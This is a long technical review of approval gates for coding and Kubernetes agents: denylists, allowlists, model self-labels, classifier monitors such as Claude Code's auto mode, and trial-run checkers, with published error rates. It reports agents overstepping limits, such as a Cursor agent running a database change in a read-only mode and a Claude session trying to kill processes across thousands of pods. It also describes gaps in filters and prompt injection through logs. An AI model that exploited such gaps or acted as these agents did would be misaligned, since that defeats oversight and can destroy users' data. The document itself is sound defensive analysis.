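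Ona's *Command Deny List* describes a gate that lets commands run unless they match an entry on a list, which administrators use to enforce company policy on coding agents. The entry `shutdown` blocks only that exact text, while `shutdown*` also blocks the command when options follow it. If an administrator leaves out the asterisk, the rule looks right on the settings page but misses most real uses of the command.

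Denylists in use have many such gaps. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 of them from public software projects and found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent failed to block some other command with the same effect as one they did block. People who write these lists overlook obscure programs, but they also leave out versatile ones on purpose because the agent needs them for harmless work. Chen and Lin estimate that completing a list would take 217 more commands on average, and their test covered only operations on files. In most of the agents they describe, a command on neither the allowlist nor the denylist goes to a person or a second model, so a command the denylist misses is reviewed instead of refused. If the default is "run", the command runs without review.

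An allowlist can fail just as silently if an entry is wrong. Someone who adds `kubectl config` because they often view the current context has also allowed the agent to switch contexts without a prompt. The advantage of an allowlist is therefore limited to commands that nobody thought about. For commands on the list, safety depends on whether the entry is safe with every flag and argument that can follow.

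Combining an allowlist with a denylist can reintroduce the denylist's weakness. The sample configuration from Holmes allows `kubectl get` and denies `kubectl get secret`. Commands that begin with `kubectl get` therefore run by default, and Secrets are protected only from requests that the one denylist entry matches. KubeIntellect and kubectl-readonly parse the command and then check the object type, which is more reliable because it depends less on how the model phrases the command.

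When a command matches both a denylist entry and an allowlist entry, the denylist normally takes precedence. AgentScope also lets a tool developer mark an approval prompt so that allow rules can't override it in the normal modes. In its example, a rule written for a staging system allows every deployment, but a deployment to production would still trigger a prompt. Alice could protect her production context in the same way.

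### Where fixed rules go wrong

kubectl accepts general flags, such as the namespace or the context, before the subcommand as well as after it. A prefix rule for `kubectl get` matches `kubectl get pods -n shop` but not `kubectl -n shop get pods`, which does the same thing. Evaneos gives this mismatch as one of the reasons for writing agent-callable instead of relying on the prefix rules in Claude Code's settings. On an allowlist it costs a needless prompt. On a denylist the same mismatch means that a rule doesn't apply to a command it was meant for, so a filter that refuses commands needs a parser more than one that only approves them.

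A filter that matches prefixes also has to check where the prefix ends. If it compares character by character, an entry for `kubectl get` also matches `kubectl get-all`, which runs a plugin that may well be harmless but that nobody decided to allow. JetBrains's rules for its coding agent, Junie, compare whole words by default, so an entry for `git` covers `git status` but not a separate program whose name starts with "git".

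Some kubectl commands, such as `rollout`, have subcommands that only read and others that make changes, so allowlist entries for them need to include the subcommand. HolmesGPT's core list has no entry for `rollout`, so by default HolmesGPT requests approval before checking a rollout's status. An operator can avoid this by adding `kubectl rollout status`. The shorter entry `kubectl rollout` would also allow restarts without approval. kubectl-readonly has separate lists of permitted subcommands for `config`, `auth` and `rollout`, which makes such an overly broad entry less likely.

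A rule that checks only the program's name also misses flags such as the `-i` of `sed`. agent-callable's configuration can record which flags make a program write, which argument names the destination, and which flags should never be allowed. When `sed` appears with `-i`, the filter checks whether the file is in a directory where the user permits writing. Without the flag, it lets `sed` run. Somebody has to work out these settings for each program and keep them up to date. Evaneos lists as a known limitation that the rules don't fully cover one way of naming a copy's destination.

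Some commands have effects that their text doesn't show, and a filter can at best recognize those commands. When a program such as `timeout` or `xargs` runs another command, agent-callable applies the same rules to the inner command. It won't approve shell built-ins that execute text or files the parser can't inspect. KubeIntellect's check on configuration files catches malformed ones, but a well-formed file can still overwrite the checkout Deployment. KubeIntellect's agents can also write their own programs, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini run in a sandbox with limits on files, network access and running time, rather than trying to classify them.

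### What the authors claim and what tests have found

Developers make modest claims for these filters. Evaneos tells users to treat agent-callable "as a convenience layer, not as a security boundary", and warns that a determined or creative agent may find ways around it. Soyvural compares kubectl-ro to a seatbelt and recommends using RBAC as well. *bashkit* (2025), the package that checks shell scripts for the coding agent Sketch, carries a notice in capitals that its check provides no security against malicious actors. The check is meant to catch straightforward mistakes, in which a model does something it was told not to do.

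These warnings matter for Alice even if she trusts her model. An agent that diagnoses faults reads logs, and anyone who can make the checkout service log a message can put text in front of the model. A command that results from such text may be a deliberate attack, and the filters aren't offered as protection against that. A static filter is a good remedy when a model mistakenly writes `delete` instead of `get`.

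Measurements are scarce, and the ones that exist concern general shell commands more than kubectl. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested several checkers in July 2026 on 549 commands, of which they labelled 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most of the dangerous ones came from collections of simulated attacks. Four of the checkers used only fixed rules (counts worked out from the published percentages):

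| Checker | Dangerous commands stopped, of 220 | Safe commands stopped, of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 38 | 0 |
| Approximation of ClawGuard's rules | 54 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of OpenClaw's four layers | 126 | 1 |
| CARE with its language model switched off | 167 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues built their own checker, CARE. Its static part took a third of a millisecond per command on average and missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. They also switched off its components one at a time. It stopped 161 dangerous commands without the syntax tree, only six fewer than before, but 116 without the component that examines file paths and 93 without the one that assigns each program a risk class. On this set, knowing what programs do helped far more than knowing the shell's grammar, which fits the trouble that flags and split subcommands cause for prefix rules. The result could be different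 for an agent that writes more loops and pipelines.

These figures don't measure the rates of missed and needless prompts in the sense used for Alice's gate. For example, this test counts installing a software package as safe, even though it changes the machine. The test set comes from the same researchers as CARE, although they kept the commands they used for tuning separate from the ones they tested on.

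*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) came closer to dividing commands into those that read and those that change something. In November 2026, Li ran the checkers of eight coding agents on ordinary commands, of which 161 only read and 316 did more. Two checkers let just 2 of the 316 run, but asked needlessly about 28 and 37 of the 161. At the other extreme, one checker asked about none of the 161 and let 219 of the 316 run, though it was using its standard check rather than the read-only policy Li gave the rest. Two other checkers each asked about 4 of the 161, but one let 12 of the 316 run and the other let 48 run, so better rules can evidently reduce missed prompts without adding needless ones.

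Alice needs to measure the error rates for her own cluster herself, because its mix of commands is different and most of them start with `kubectl`. She can do this with old commands, since a static filter can classify them without running them. agent-callable, kubectl-readonly and kubectl-ro each have a mode that only reports the decision. She can collect a few weeks of commands her agent has proposed, have a colleague mark which of them change something, and compare those marks with the filter's decisions to get both error rates. She can repeat the test whenever someone edits the list.

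## Letting the model label its own commands

Some tools have the model label each command it proposes as safe or mutating, which avoids the work of writing and updating a static filter's rules. A model that can write `kubectl rollout restart` can usually also recognize that the command changes something. The program already sends the model a schema describing the arguments each tool takes, and the schema can include a field for this self-label. The gate uses the label to determine whether the command needs a person's approval.

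### A flag in the tool call

Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, part of the documentation for a coding agent, describes such a gate. Cline has no fixed allowlist. The model sets a flag called `requires_approval` on each command, based on the command and its arguments. Two of the user's settings determine what the flag does:

| The user's settings | Command the model marks as safe | Command the model marks as requiring approval |
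|---|---|---|
| Both off | Asks | Asks |
| "Execute safe commands" on | Runs | Asks |
| "Execute all commands" on as well | Runs | Runs |

The flag matters only in the middle row, which suits a user who is tired of approving `git status` but still wants to review deletions before they run. Cline recommends leaving both settings off until the user has a specific reason to turn them on.

According to Cline, the model commonly labels builds, test runs and commands like `ls -la` as safe, and package installs, file moves and in-place edits with `sed -i` as needing approval. Cline calls these "examples, not guarantees". Because the model generates a new label each time, it may label the same command differently on different occasions, and there is no rule to look up when a label is wrong.

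k13d, which classifies commands by fixed rules, doesn't ask for a label. The tool call in its documentation's example contains only the command.

### kubectl-ai's three answers

On 4 May 2025, kubectl-ai was still a small program, with about 4,700 lines of Go code according to *Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis of the project. Its kubectl tool took two arguments. `command` held the complete command line, and in `modifies_resource` the model stated whether the command modifies a Kubernetes resource. The schema described three values for this field: "yes", "no", and "unknown" for a command whose effect is unknown. For the restart in Alice's shop, the tool call would look like this:

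```
{
  "name": "kubectl",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop",
    "modifies_resource": "yes"
  }
}
```

The schema defines only the model's answers, and other code determines how the gate responds to them. Google Cloud's documentation doesn't explain how kubectl-ai identifies the commands that need confirmation. The project has probably changed a lot since May 2025. Anyone who relies on its confirmation prompts would need to check whether the model's label still affects them in the version they run, whether the program also applies fixed rules, and which takes precedence when they conflict.

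The value "unknown" is a sensible addition because, without it, a model that proposes an unfamiliar plugin has to guess. But it helps only if the gate requires human approval for commands with that label. A gate that requires approval only when the label is "yes" will run an "unknown" command without review, while a gate that skips approval only when the label is "no" will hold the command for a person to approve. Testing the gates with only a clear read and a clear deletion won't reveal this difference.

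They also differ when the label is missing or malformed. The May 2025 schema named the three values in the field's description but didn't restrict the field to them or make it required, so a model could omit the label or write something else. Some models are more likely to do this than others. kubectl-ai works with models from several companies and with small ones on the user's own computer, and Google Cloud notes that some of the local ones need special prompting to call tools. Unlike a static filter's error rate, a self-label's may change when Alice switches models.

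A label can also be correct and still lead to a missed prompt, because `modifies_resource` asks a narrow question. All the commands below arguably deserve the answer "no":

| Command | Modifies a Kubernetes resource? | What it changes or discloses |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl config use-context production` | No | Sends Alice's later commands to another cluster |
| `kubectl cp`, from a container to the laptop | No | May overwrite a local file |
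| `kubectl exec`, running a program that updates a database | No, if "resource" means an object in the Kubernetes API | Alters the shop's data |
| `kubectl get secret payment-key -n shop -o yaml` | No | Puts a credential into the model's context |

Cline's question, whether a command requires approval, is wider, and a model could reasonably answer yes for all four. But that answer is a judgement, and two careful colleagues could disagree about it, whereas they could settle what a command modifies by looking it up or trying it. The factual question is therefore easier to test, and the answer depends less on what the model thinks the user wants. A builder could widen the factual question by asking whether the command could change anything in the cluster, on the machine it runs on, or in a system it connects to. A second field could record whether the output may contain credentials or customers'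 data.

### Pauses in the code and questions the model must remember

A self-label lies between two other ways of getting a person's confirmation, both of which KubeIntellect uses. The program can pause at a fixed point whatever the model writes, or the model can be instructed to stop and ask.

KubeIntellect includes an agent called CodeGenerator, which writes new tools when the existing ones can't do what the user wants. The confirmation before it works as follows:

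1. The workflow reaches the point where it would start CodeGenerator. The program stops there and saves its state in a database.
2. The program sends the user a request for approval, with an identifier under which the server can later record the decision.
3. The user answers with one of a fixed set of words, such as "approve" or "deny".
4. After an approval, the program resumes from the saved state. After a denial, it deletes the saved state and ends the workflow. If nobody answers within an hour, the saved state expires and the user has to start again.

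Before the Deletion agent calls any delete tool, it is supposed to write "I'm about to delete X in namespace Y — confirm?" in the chat and wait for the user's reply. The program saves no state and needs no special handling for the answer.

If the Deletion agent calls the delete tool without writing its message, this confirmation doesn't stop the call. The model also has to interpret the reply. If Alice answers "isn't that the one with the orders?", she probably wants the agent to wait. A good model will interpret her reply that way, but the program doesn't check that it did. A missed question won't necessarily lead to an unapproved deletion in every installation, because KubeIntellect's `run_kubectl` tool separately pauses for approval. The guide that describes the two confirmations doesn't mention that pause, so operators would benefit from checking which deletions go through it.

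It seems odd that writing code gets the stronger confirmation, since a deletion can destroy the shop's data immediately, while CodeGenerator hasn't produced anything to review when the user approves it. KubeIntellect suggests reviewing the generated code before deployment even after an approval. One possible reason deletion gets the weaker confirmation is that the built-in pause comes before an agent starts, when the Deletion agent hasn't yet chosen an object for the approval request to name. If the pause came between the agent's tool call and its execution, the request could name the object, and the program would wait whether or not the model generated a request for approval.

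Approval pauses written in code can fail too. KubeIntellect's doesn't work if the request lacks a user ID, and if the database is unavailable, the guide says that approval "will be disabled gracefully". This could mean that CodeGenerator stays off or that it runs without approval. An operator can find out which by stopping the database in a test installation, and KubeIntellect logs a message when the database is missing. It is much harder to test whether a model will always ask for approval, because it may ask correctly a hundred times and then not ask in a longer or more confusing conversation.

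Some confirmation steps exist only as instructions to the model. gemini-cli-extensions' *Accidental Data Loss Prevention*, a file that an agent can load, instructs the model to stop before any command that causes irreversible data loss, explain the impact of the deletion and why it seems necessary, and proceed only after the user clearly agrees. These instructions are probably worth including because the explanation would be useful in an approval prompt. However, they prevent data loss only when the model correctly identifies the loss as irreversible and then follows them.

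A case from 2026 shows how this can go wrong. The code editor Cursor has an Ask mode, in which its agent is supposed to answer questions without changing anything. In *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports asking the agent to "give me the command to run on postgres" and adding a list of containers. One of them held the user's local copy of Postgres, a database program. The agent ran the command instead of printing it, which added two columns to a table and filled in dates but didn't break anything.

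A reply in the thread, written on the Cursor team's behalf, says that the program itself blocks file edits in Ask mode. For shell commands, Cursor relies on a sandbox, where the platform supports one, and on instructions in the system prompt. The reply acknowledges that with other companies' models, such as the Kimi K2.5 this user had chosen, "prompt level enforcement doesn't always work". It calls this a known limitation of the architecture and says the team is working on stricter enforcement in the tools themselves. Until then, it recommends making Cursor ask before running commands that contain text such as `psql` or `docker exec`. It also says that telling the model not to run the command reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

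When the user complained, the model correctly named the two database statements that had made changes and explained that they violated Ask mode. This is weak evidence of what it would have written beforehand, because the user had already told it that something was wrong, but it suggests that a `modifies_resource` field might have helped. A model that ignores an instruction not to change anything may still label the command "yes", and the program can act on that label. Cline's flag might not have helped. Judging by the reply, the model may have taken the user's words as an instruction to execute the command, in which case it could easily have concluded that the user had already approved it.

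### Why a label can be wrong

The model labels a command before it runs, so the label is a prediction of the command's effect. The command alone often makes the effect clear, as with `kubectl delete pod checkout-1`. But `kubectl apply -f fix.yaml` may change nothing if the cluster already matches the file, and `./check-health.sh` may restart a service. To be sure about such commands, the model must have already seen the relevant file, and for some it also needs the current state of the cluster. The field's only option for expressing doubt is "unknown", so a "no" looks the same whether the model is sure or guessing.

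A more serious problem is that the same model writes both the command and its label in the same conversation, so one mistake can affect both. Suppose Alice's agent needs to list the earlier revisions of the checkout Deployment. The right command is `kubectl rollout history`, but the model confuses the subcommands and proposes `kubectl rollout undo`, which restores the previous revision. If the model treats `undo` as a command that lists revisions, it will also label the command harmless. A filter with a separate entry for each `rollout` subcommand would require approval for `undo`, because its author checked what the subcommand does independently of Alice's task.

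This argument applies mainly to mistakes about what a command does, since only those are likely to affect both the command and its label. In Alice's first case, the model mistook a memory limit for a memory leak and proposed a restart that wouldn't help, but it would probably still have labelled the restart correctly as a command that changes something. Mistakes about the cluster or the user's request usually don't affect a factual label, though they can distort a label like Cline's, which indicates whether the user needs to approve the command.

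The tone of the conversation can also affect a label. If Alice has complained twice about needless approval prompts, the model generates its next label from text that includes those complaints. She wanted fewer prompts for `get` and `logs`, but the model could well label all commands more leniently. A static filter avoids this problem because it doesn't take the conversation as input.

Logs also become part of the conversation. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company's coding agent, warns that tool outputs might contain injected instructions. Text that can influence which command a model proposes can also influence how the model labels it, so the model shouldn't have the final word on whether its own command needs approval. A filter that looks only at the command doesn't see the log, although the log may still affect which commands reach the filter. Snowflake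 also tells users not to treat its agent's model-based approval as a security boundary, because the decisions are probabilistic. Cline's flag and `modifies_resource` are just as probabilistic, and unlike a separate classifier's decisions, they come from the same model that proposed the command.

### What a label adds to a list

Lists fail on commands that nobody foresaw, and the model's label is most useful for those commands. A model is trained on a great deal of documentation and many scripts, so it can often describe what a plugin does even if the filter's author never heard of it. It can also interpret unusual flags without a rule for them. If the model just wrote `check-health.sh`, the script is still in its context, so it can label the script by its contents.

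The model also receives the user's request. The software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that permission systems such as RBAC check verbs, while people give agents requests like "Help me clean up the staging environment". RBAC can determine whether the agent may delete pods, but neither it nor a static filter can determine whether the user wanted these particular pods cleaned up, because neither receives the request.

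A label could help with this, but only if it records whether the user requested this particular change. `modifies_resource` is "yes" for any deletion, whether or not the user wanted it, so it uses none of what the model knows about the request. A field for whether the user requested the change would use that knowledge, but it would be wrong whenever the model misread the request, as in the Cursor case. It seems reasonable for the gate to stop if the model reports that the user didn't ask for the change. If the model reports that the user did ask, it still seems reasonable to show Alice the prompt, since she can check this in a second when she reads it.

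There is also some evidence that models have information about a command before they write it. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati examined a coding model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Just before the model wrote a shell command, a single linear readout, essentially a weighted sum of these numbers, indicated whether the command would change a file that existed before the agent arrived. It did so on most of the calls where the model wrote no reasoning.

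This doesn't show that a self-label would be accurate. A label is text, like the model's written reasoning, and the readout predicted changes better than any method Sarfati applied to that reasoning, including having a second model judge it. So a model's label may omit information that is present in its internal state. Asking a direct question in a dedicated field might bring out more of this information than reading the reasoning does, but that would need testing. A gate could in principle use the readout instead of a label, but this requires access to the model's activations, which Alice doesn't have if an outside company hosts the model.

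### Combining a label with a filter

A tool that has both a static filter and a self-label needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose Alice's agent proposes 100 commands a week, 6 mutating and 94 harmless. All the rates in this example are invented. The filter misses 2 percent of the mutating commands, and the label misses 5 percent. The filter flags 10 percent of the harmless commands and the label flags 3 percent. If their errors are independent, four possible rules give these weekly averages:

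| The gate asks when | Missed prompts | Needless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| the filter flags the command | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 | 94 × 0.10 = 9.4 |
| the label flags the command | 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 94 × 0.03 = 2.8 |
| either one flags it | 6 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.006 | 94 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.97) = 11.9 |
| both flag it | 6 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.41 | 94 × 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.3 |

A mutating command runs without approval about every three weeks with the label alone and about every eight weeks with the filter alone. If the gate requires approval when either one flags a command, a mutating command runs without approval only when both miss it, which happens about once in three years. If the gate requires approval only when both flag a command, a miss by either one is enough, and a mutating command runs without approval every two and a half weeks, more often than with either one alone.

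Three years is too optimistic because the errors won't be independent. The commands that a filter misses are often hard for a model too. For example, an allowlist entry for `kubectl config` lets the agent switch contexts without approval, and the label fails on the same command if its field covers only Kubernetes resources. A script with a harmless name can mislead both the person who wrote the allowlist entry and a model that hasn't seen the script's contents. If the label also fails on 60 percent of the commands that the filter misses, asking for approval when either one flags a command gives 6 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.072 missed prompts a week. That is twelve times as many as before, or about one every fourteen weeks.

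The "either" rule has a lower miss rate than the "both" rule, however much the filter's and the label's errors overlap. The "either" rule misses a command only if the filter and the label both miss it, so its miss rate can't exceed the filter's 0.12. The "both" rule misses every command that the label misses, so its miss rate can't be below the label's 0.30. Alice can therefore choose between the two rules without knowing the overlap, but she needs to know it to estimate how much the label helps.

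In this example, the "either" rule adds about 2.5 needless prompts a week to the filter's 9.4. If the errors are independent, that is about 22 extra prompts for each unapproved change that the label prevents. With the 60 percent overlap, it is about 53. That still seems acceptable for a production cluster, provided that Alice reads the prompts. She might reasonably leave the label out for a test cluster that she can rebuild in ten minutes.

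The "both" rule cuts needless prompts from 9.4 a week to 0.3. Few developers would say their gate ignores its own filter, but a gate does something similar if it lets the label decide the commands that the filter has no entry for. In the earlier made-up example of 10 such commands, 2 of which changed something, asking about all of them gave Alice 8 needless prompts. If the label decides instead and misses 5 percent of the mutating commands, nearly all the needless prompts disappear and only 0.1 prompts are missed. But 5 percent was the label's error rate on mutating commands in general, and commands missing from the filter are unusual. If the label misses a quarter of the mutating ones, that adds up to 0.5 missed prompts for every 100 commands, more than under any rule in the table.

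A gate that runs unlisted commands by default misses both changes. If it asked for approval whenever the label wasn't "no", it would miss an average of 0.1 changes with the optimistic error rate and 0.5 with the pessimistic one. A label therefore helps most when the gate uses a denylist. Changing the default would be better, but a team that can't do that yet can add the label.

In both kinds of gate, then, a label may add a prompt but should not remove one. The code for this is short. It uses the `classify` and `strictest` functions of the static filter, and treats every label except a clear "no" as a reason to ask:

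```
decide(call):
    from_filter = classify(call.command)
    if call.modifies_resource == "no":
        from_label = RUN
    else:                                   # "yes", "unknown", missing or malformed
        from_label = ASK
    return strictest(from_filter, from_label)
```

A label can't change the filter's decision to return ASK or REFUSE. A wrong "no" can therefore only let through commands the filter would have allowed without it, while a wrong "yes" takes a few seconds of Alice's time.

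The labels can still help reduce needless prompts, as long as a person makes any changes to the allowlist. The program can log each command with the filter's verdict and the model's label. When the filter would run a command that the model labelled "yes", an allowlist entry may be too broad. When the filter asks about a command that the model keeps labelling "no", and Alice approves it every time, the command may belong on the allowlist. A colleague who reviews these disagreements once a week, and looks up what the commands do, can correct the list without letting the model approve anything. Alice can also use the log to measure the label's error rates as she measured the filter's, starting a new count whenever she switches models.

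## Judging a command with a second model or a trial run

When a model labels its own command, the label can repeat the mistake that produced the command. A gate can get a more independent judgement by sending the command to a separate classifier (a second model or a second call to the same one) or by doing a trial run and checking what changes.

### What a separate classifier receives and returns

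A separate classifier has its own instructions and judges a command that another model call has already written. Unlike with a self-label, the developer can choose the classifier's input, from the command alone to most of the conversation, and can leave out the agent's explanations.

Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes the smart-approve mode of its coding agent Vibe. Vibe first applies the user's allowlist and denylist, then reuses any approval the user gave for the same call in that session. For the remaining calls, a classifier model judges the tool's arguments against the user's request. Calls it judges safe run at once, with a note explaining why. If it judges a call risky, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. Vibe prompts the user when the agent keeps making risky calls or repeats the same one, or when the classifier returns no verdict. By default,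 the classifier is a small, fast Mistral model if one is available, and otherwise the session's own model. Mistral calls the feature "a classifier, not a sandbox" and gives no error rates.

Claude Code's auto mode is more elaborate. According to Claude Code's documentation, it applies the user's rules first, then lets read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory run without review, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's prose is left out because it might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tools' output is left out because hostile text can get in through it.

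The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same input, writing out its reasoning before making the final decision. The agent receives any refusal as a tool result and looks for another way to complete the task.

In Alice's shop, the classifier would receive her question about the restarting pod and the four commands, but not the logs. Anthropic instructs it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so it might well block the rollout restart. It couldn't check whether a memory leak was the right diagnosis, because the evidence is in the output it doesn't receive.

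By default, auto mode's classifier blocks production deploys, node drains, and the creation of objects that run on every node. It also blocks writes to a shared compute cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, which a static filter couldn't do. For example, a label selector might catch other people's jobs.

A classifier can assess a command against separate rules instead of returning a single verdict. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists 28 rules, such as "change-production-state" and "permanent-deletion". The model estimates how likely each rule is to apply, and a separate policy decides what happens next. The recommended policy is to ask a human about changes to production state and block permanent deletions. A team could then change its policy without retesting the model, and trace a wrong decision to one rule.

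### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocked, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous ones it let through.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
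| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. A gate that stops a command only if two checks both flag it has the same trade-off.

Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", but a sample of 52 actions is too small to estimate it precisely. About nine of the 52 were misses, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier has changed since the test, and the documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default model.

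None of these rates measures missed or needless prompts. If Alice asks for a restart and the classifier lets it run, Anthropic counts that as a correct decision, but for a gate that should ask about every mutating command, it is a missed prompt.

The classifier did better on an easier test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of those commands and missed the other 11 percent, while the testers refused 143.

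Anthropic also had outsiders attack the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Anthropic made changes in response that cut the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to mislead each of three newer Claude models through text in web pages and tool results, and none succeeded in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without it.

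In one incident at Anthropic, the closest case to a Kubernetes operator's work, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods during a long session. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

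### The errors that a second model can share

A second model removes some causes of wrong labels. It didn't write the diagnosis, so it isn't biased toward it, and if its input omits the logs, a hostile log line can't influence it directly. But it still reads Alice's messages, so her complaints about needless approval prompts could make its labels more lenient, just as they could when the first model labels its own command.

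Vague requests remain a problem for any judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but took something the user had written as consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no model, however capable, can supply information that the request leaves out. They also point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the judge in the same way. Their argument that the industry had settled on human approval soon became outdated, because it rests on an April 2026 survey of 21 products, and auto mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans that August.

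This argument seems right about requests like "clean up staging", which a colleague couldn't interpret safely either. It is weaker when the user stated a limit and the model ignored it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails for that failure by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the permission. Alice could build a few such pairs from her own sessions, telling the agent to restart checkout in one version and to wait until she has looked at the logs in the other. If a classifier gives the restart command the same rating in both versions, it isn't taking her instructions into account.

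Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models mark each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and they overrated weaker models, especially those from their own family. If the agent confuses `rollout undo` with `rollout history`, a classifier that makes the same mistake will let the command pass.

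*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the overlap. It measures the correlation between two judges' errors, φ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges fail on exactly the same items. For a panel of k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

nine judges, φ = 0.391:   9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
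two judges,  φ = 0.391:   2 / (1 + 1 × 0.391) = 1.44
```

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the set. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The second line of arithmetic extends the formula to a pair, such as an agent and its classifier. The result of 1.44 is only an illustration, because the judges labelled text, not commands, but it is a good reason not to multiply two error rates as if they were independent.

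The study of multiple-choice answers suggests that a classifier from another company would help, at least somewhat. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found, on sets of preference judgements, that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Neither study used shell commands. Switching provider is easy to try, and Alice can check whether it helps by counting how often both models get the same logged command wrong.

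### Caper: run the command, then decide

Some errors come from missing information, and no choice of judge fixes those. If `make clean` deletes build files in one project and the source code in another, the difference is in a file that the command doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each shell command before deciding about it:

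1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there once and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. It holds the command's output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a report of what matters: lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
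4. A model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and answers "allow" or "block" with a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the new state and passes on the output, so the command doesn't have to run again. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The approver blocked it after the report showed that it had read a credentials file and tried to open network connections, which no one could have suspected from the command's text.

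Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm. In 275 of them a file or tool output contains planted instructions, in 174 the agent may make a mistake, and in 233 the user asks for something the state of the project shows to be dangerous. YoloFS-Ext, which they built by extending an earlier set, has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each of these tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the twin is always an error.

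They compared Caper with six systems. CARE is Liu and colleagues' checker, here with its language model switched on. Three guardrail models, trained to judge text for safety, are TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and leaves it to undo the damage, and the sixth system is auto mode. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in every run below. The figures are percentages of tasks:

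| System | Harm, SABER | Completed safely, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Completed safely, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
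| Auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The gap on YoloFS-Ext is large partly because Wu and colleagues designed those tasks so that the text reveals nothing. On SABER, the fairer comparison, Caper's 95 percent interval (5.0 to 9.1 percent) doesn't overlap with auto mode's (12.2 to 18.0 percent). Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's usual classifier with the OpenAI model that Caper used, which makes the comparison between methods cleaner but means that auto mode's 14.8 percent isn't the product's own rate. They also corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. With the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0 percent and auto mode's was 16.0 percent.

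The most informative test kept the approver model the same and changed only its evidence. When the approver saw the conversation but no report, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 17.6 percent and the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When it also saw effects that a model had predicted by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but it still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. With observed effects instead, harm was 7.8 percent and the approver blocked 1.0 percent of the twins. A cautious classifier can therefore prevent hidden harm without running anything, if the user tolerates frequent refusals, while observing the effects mainly reduces needless blocks.

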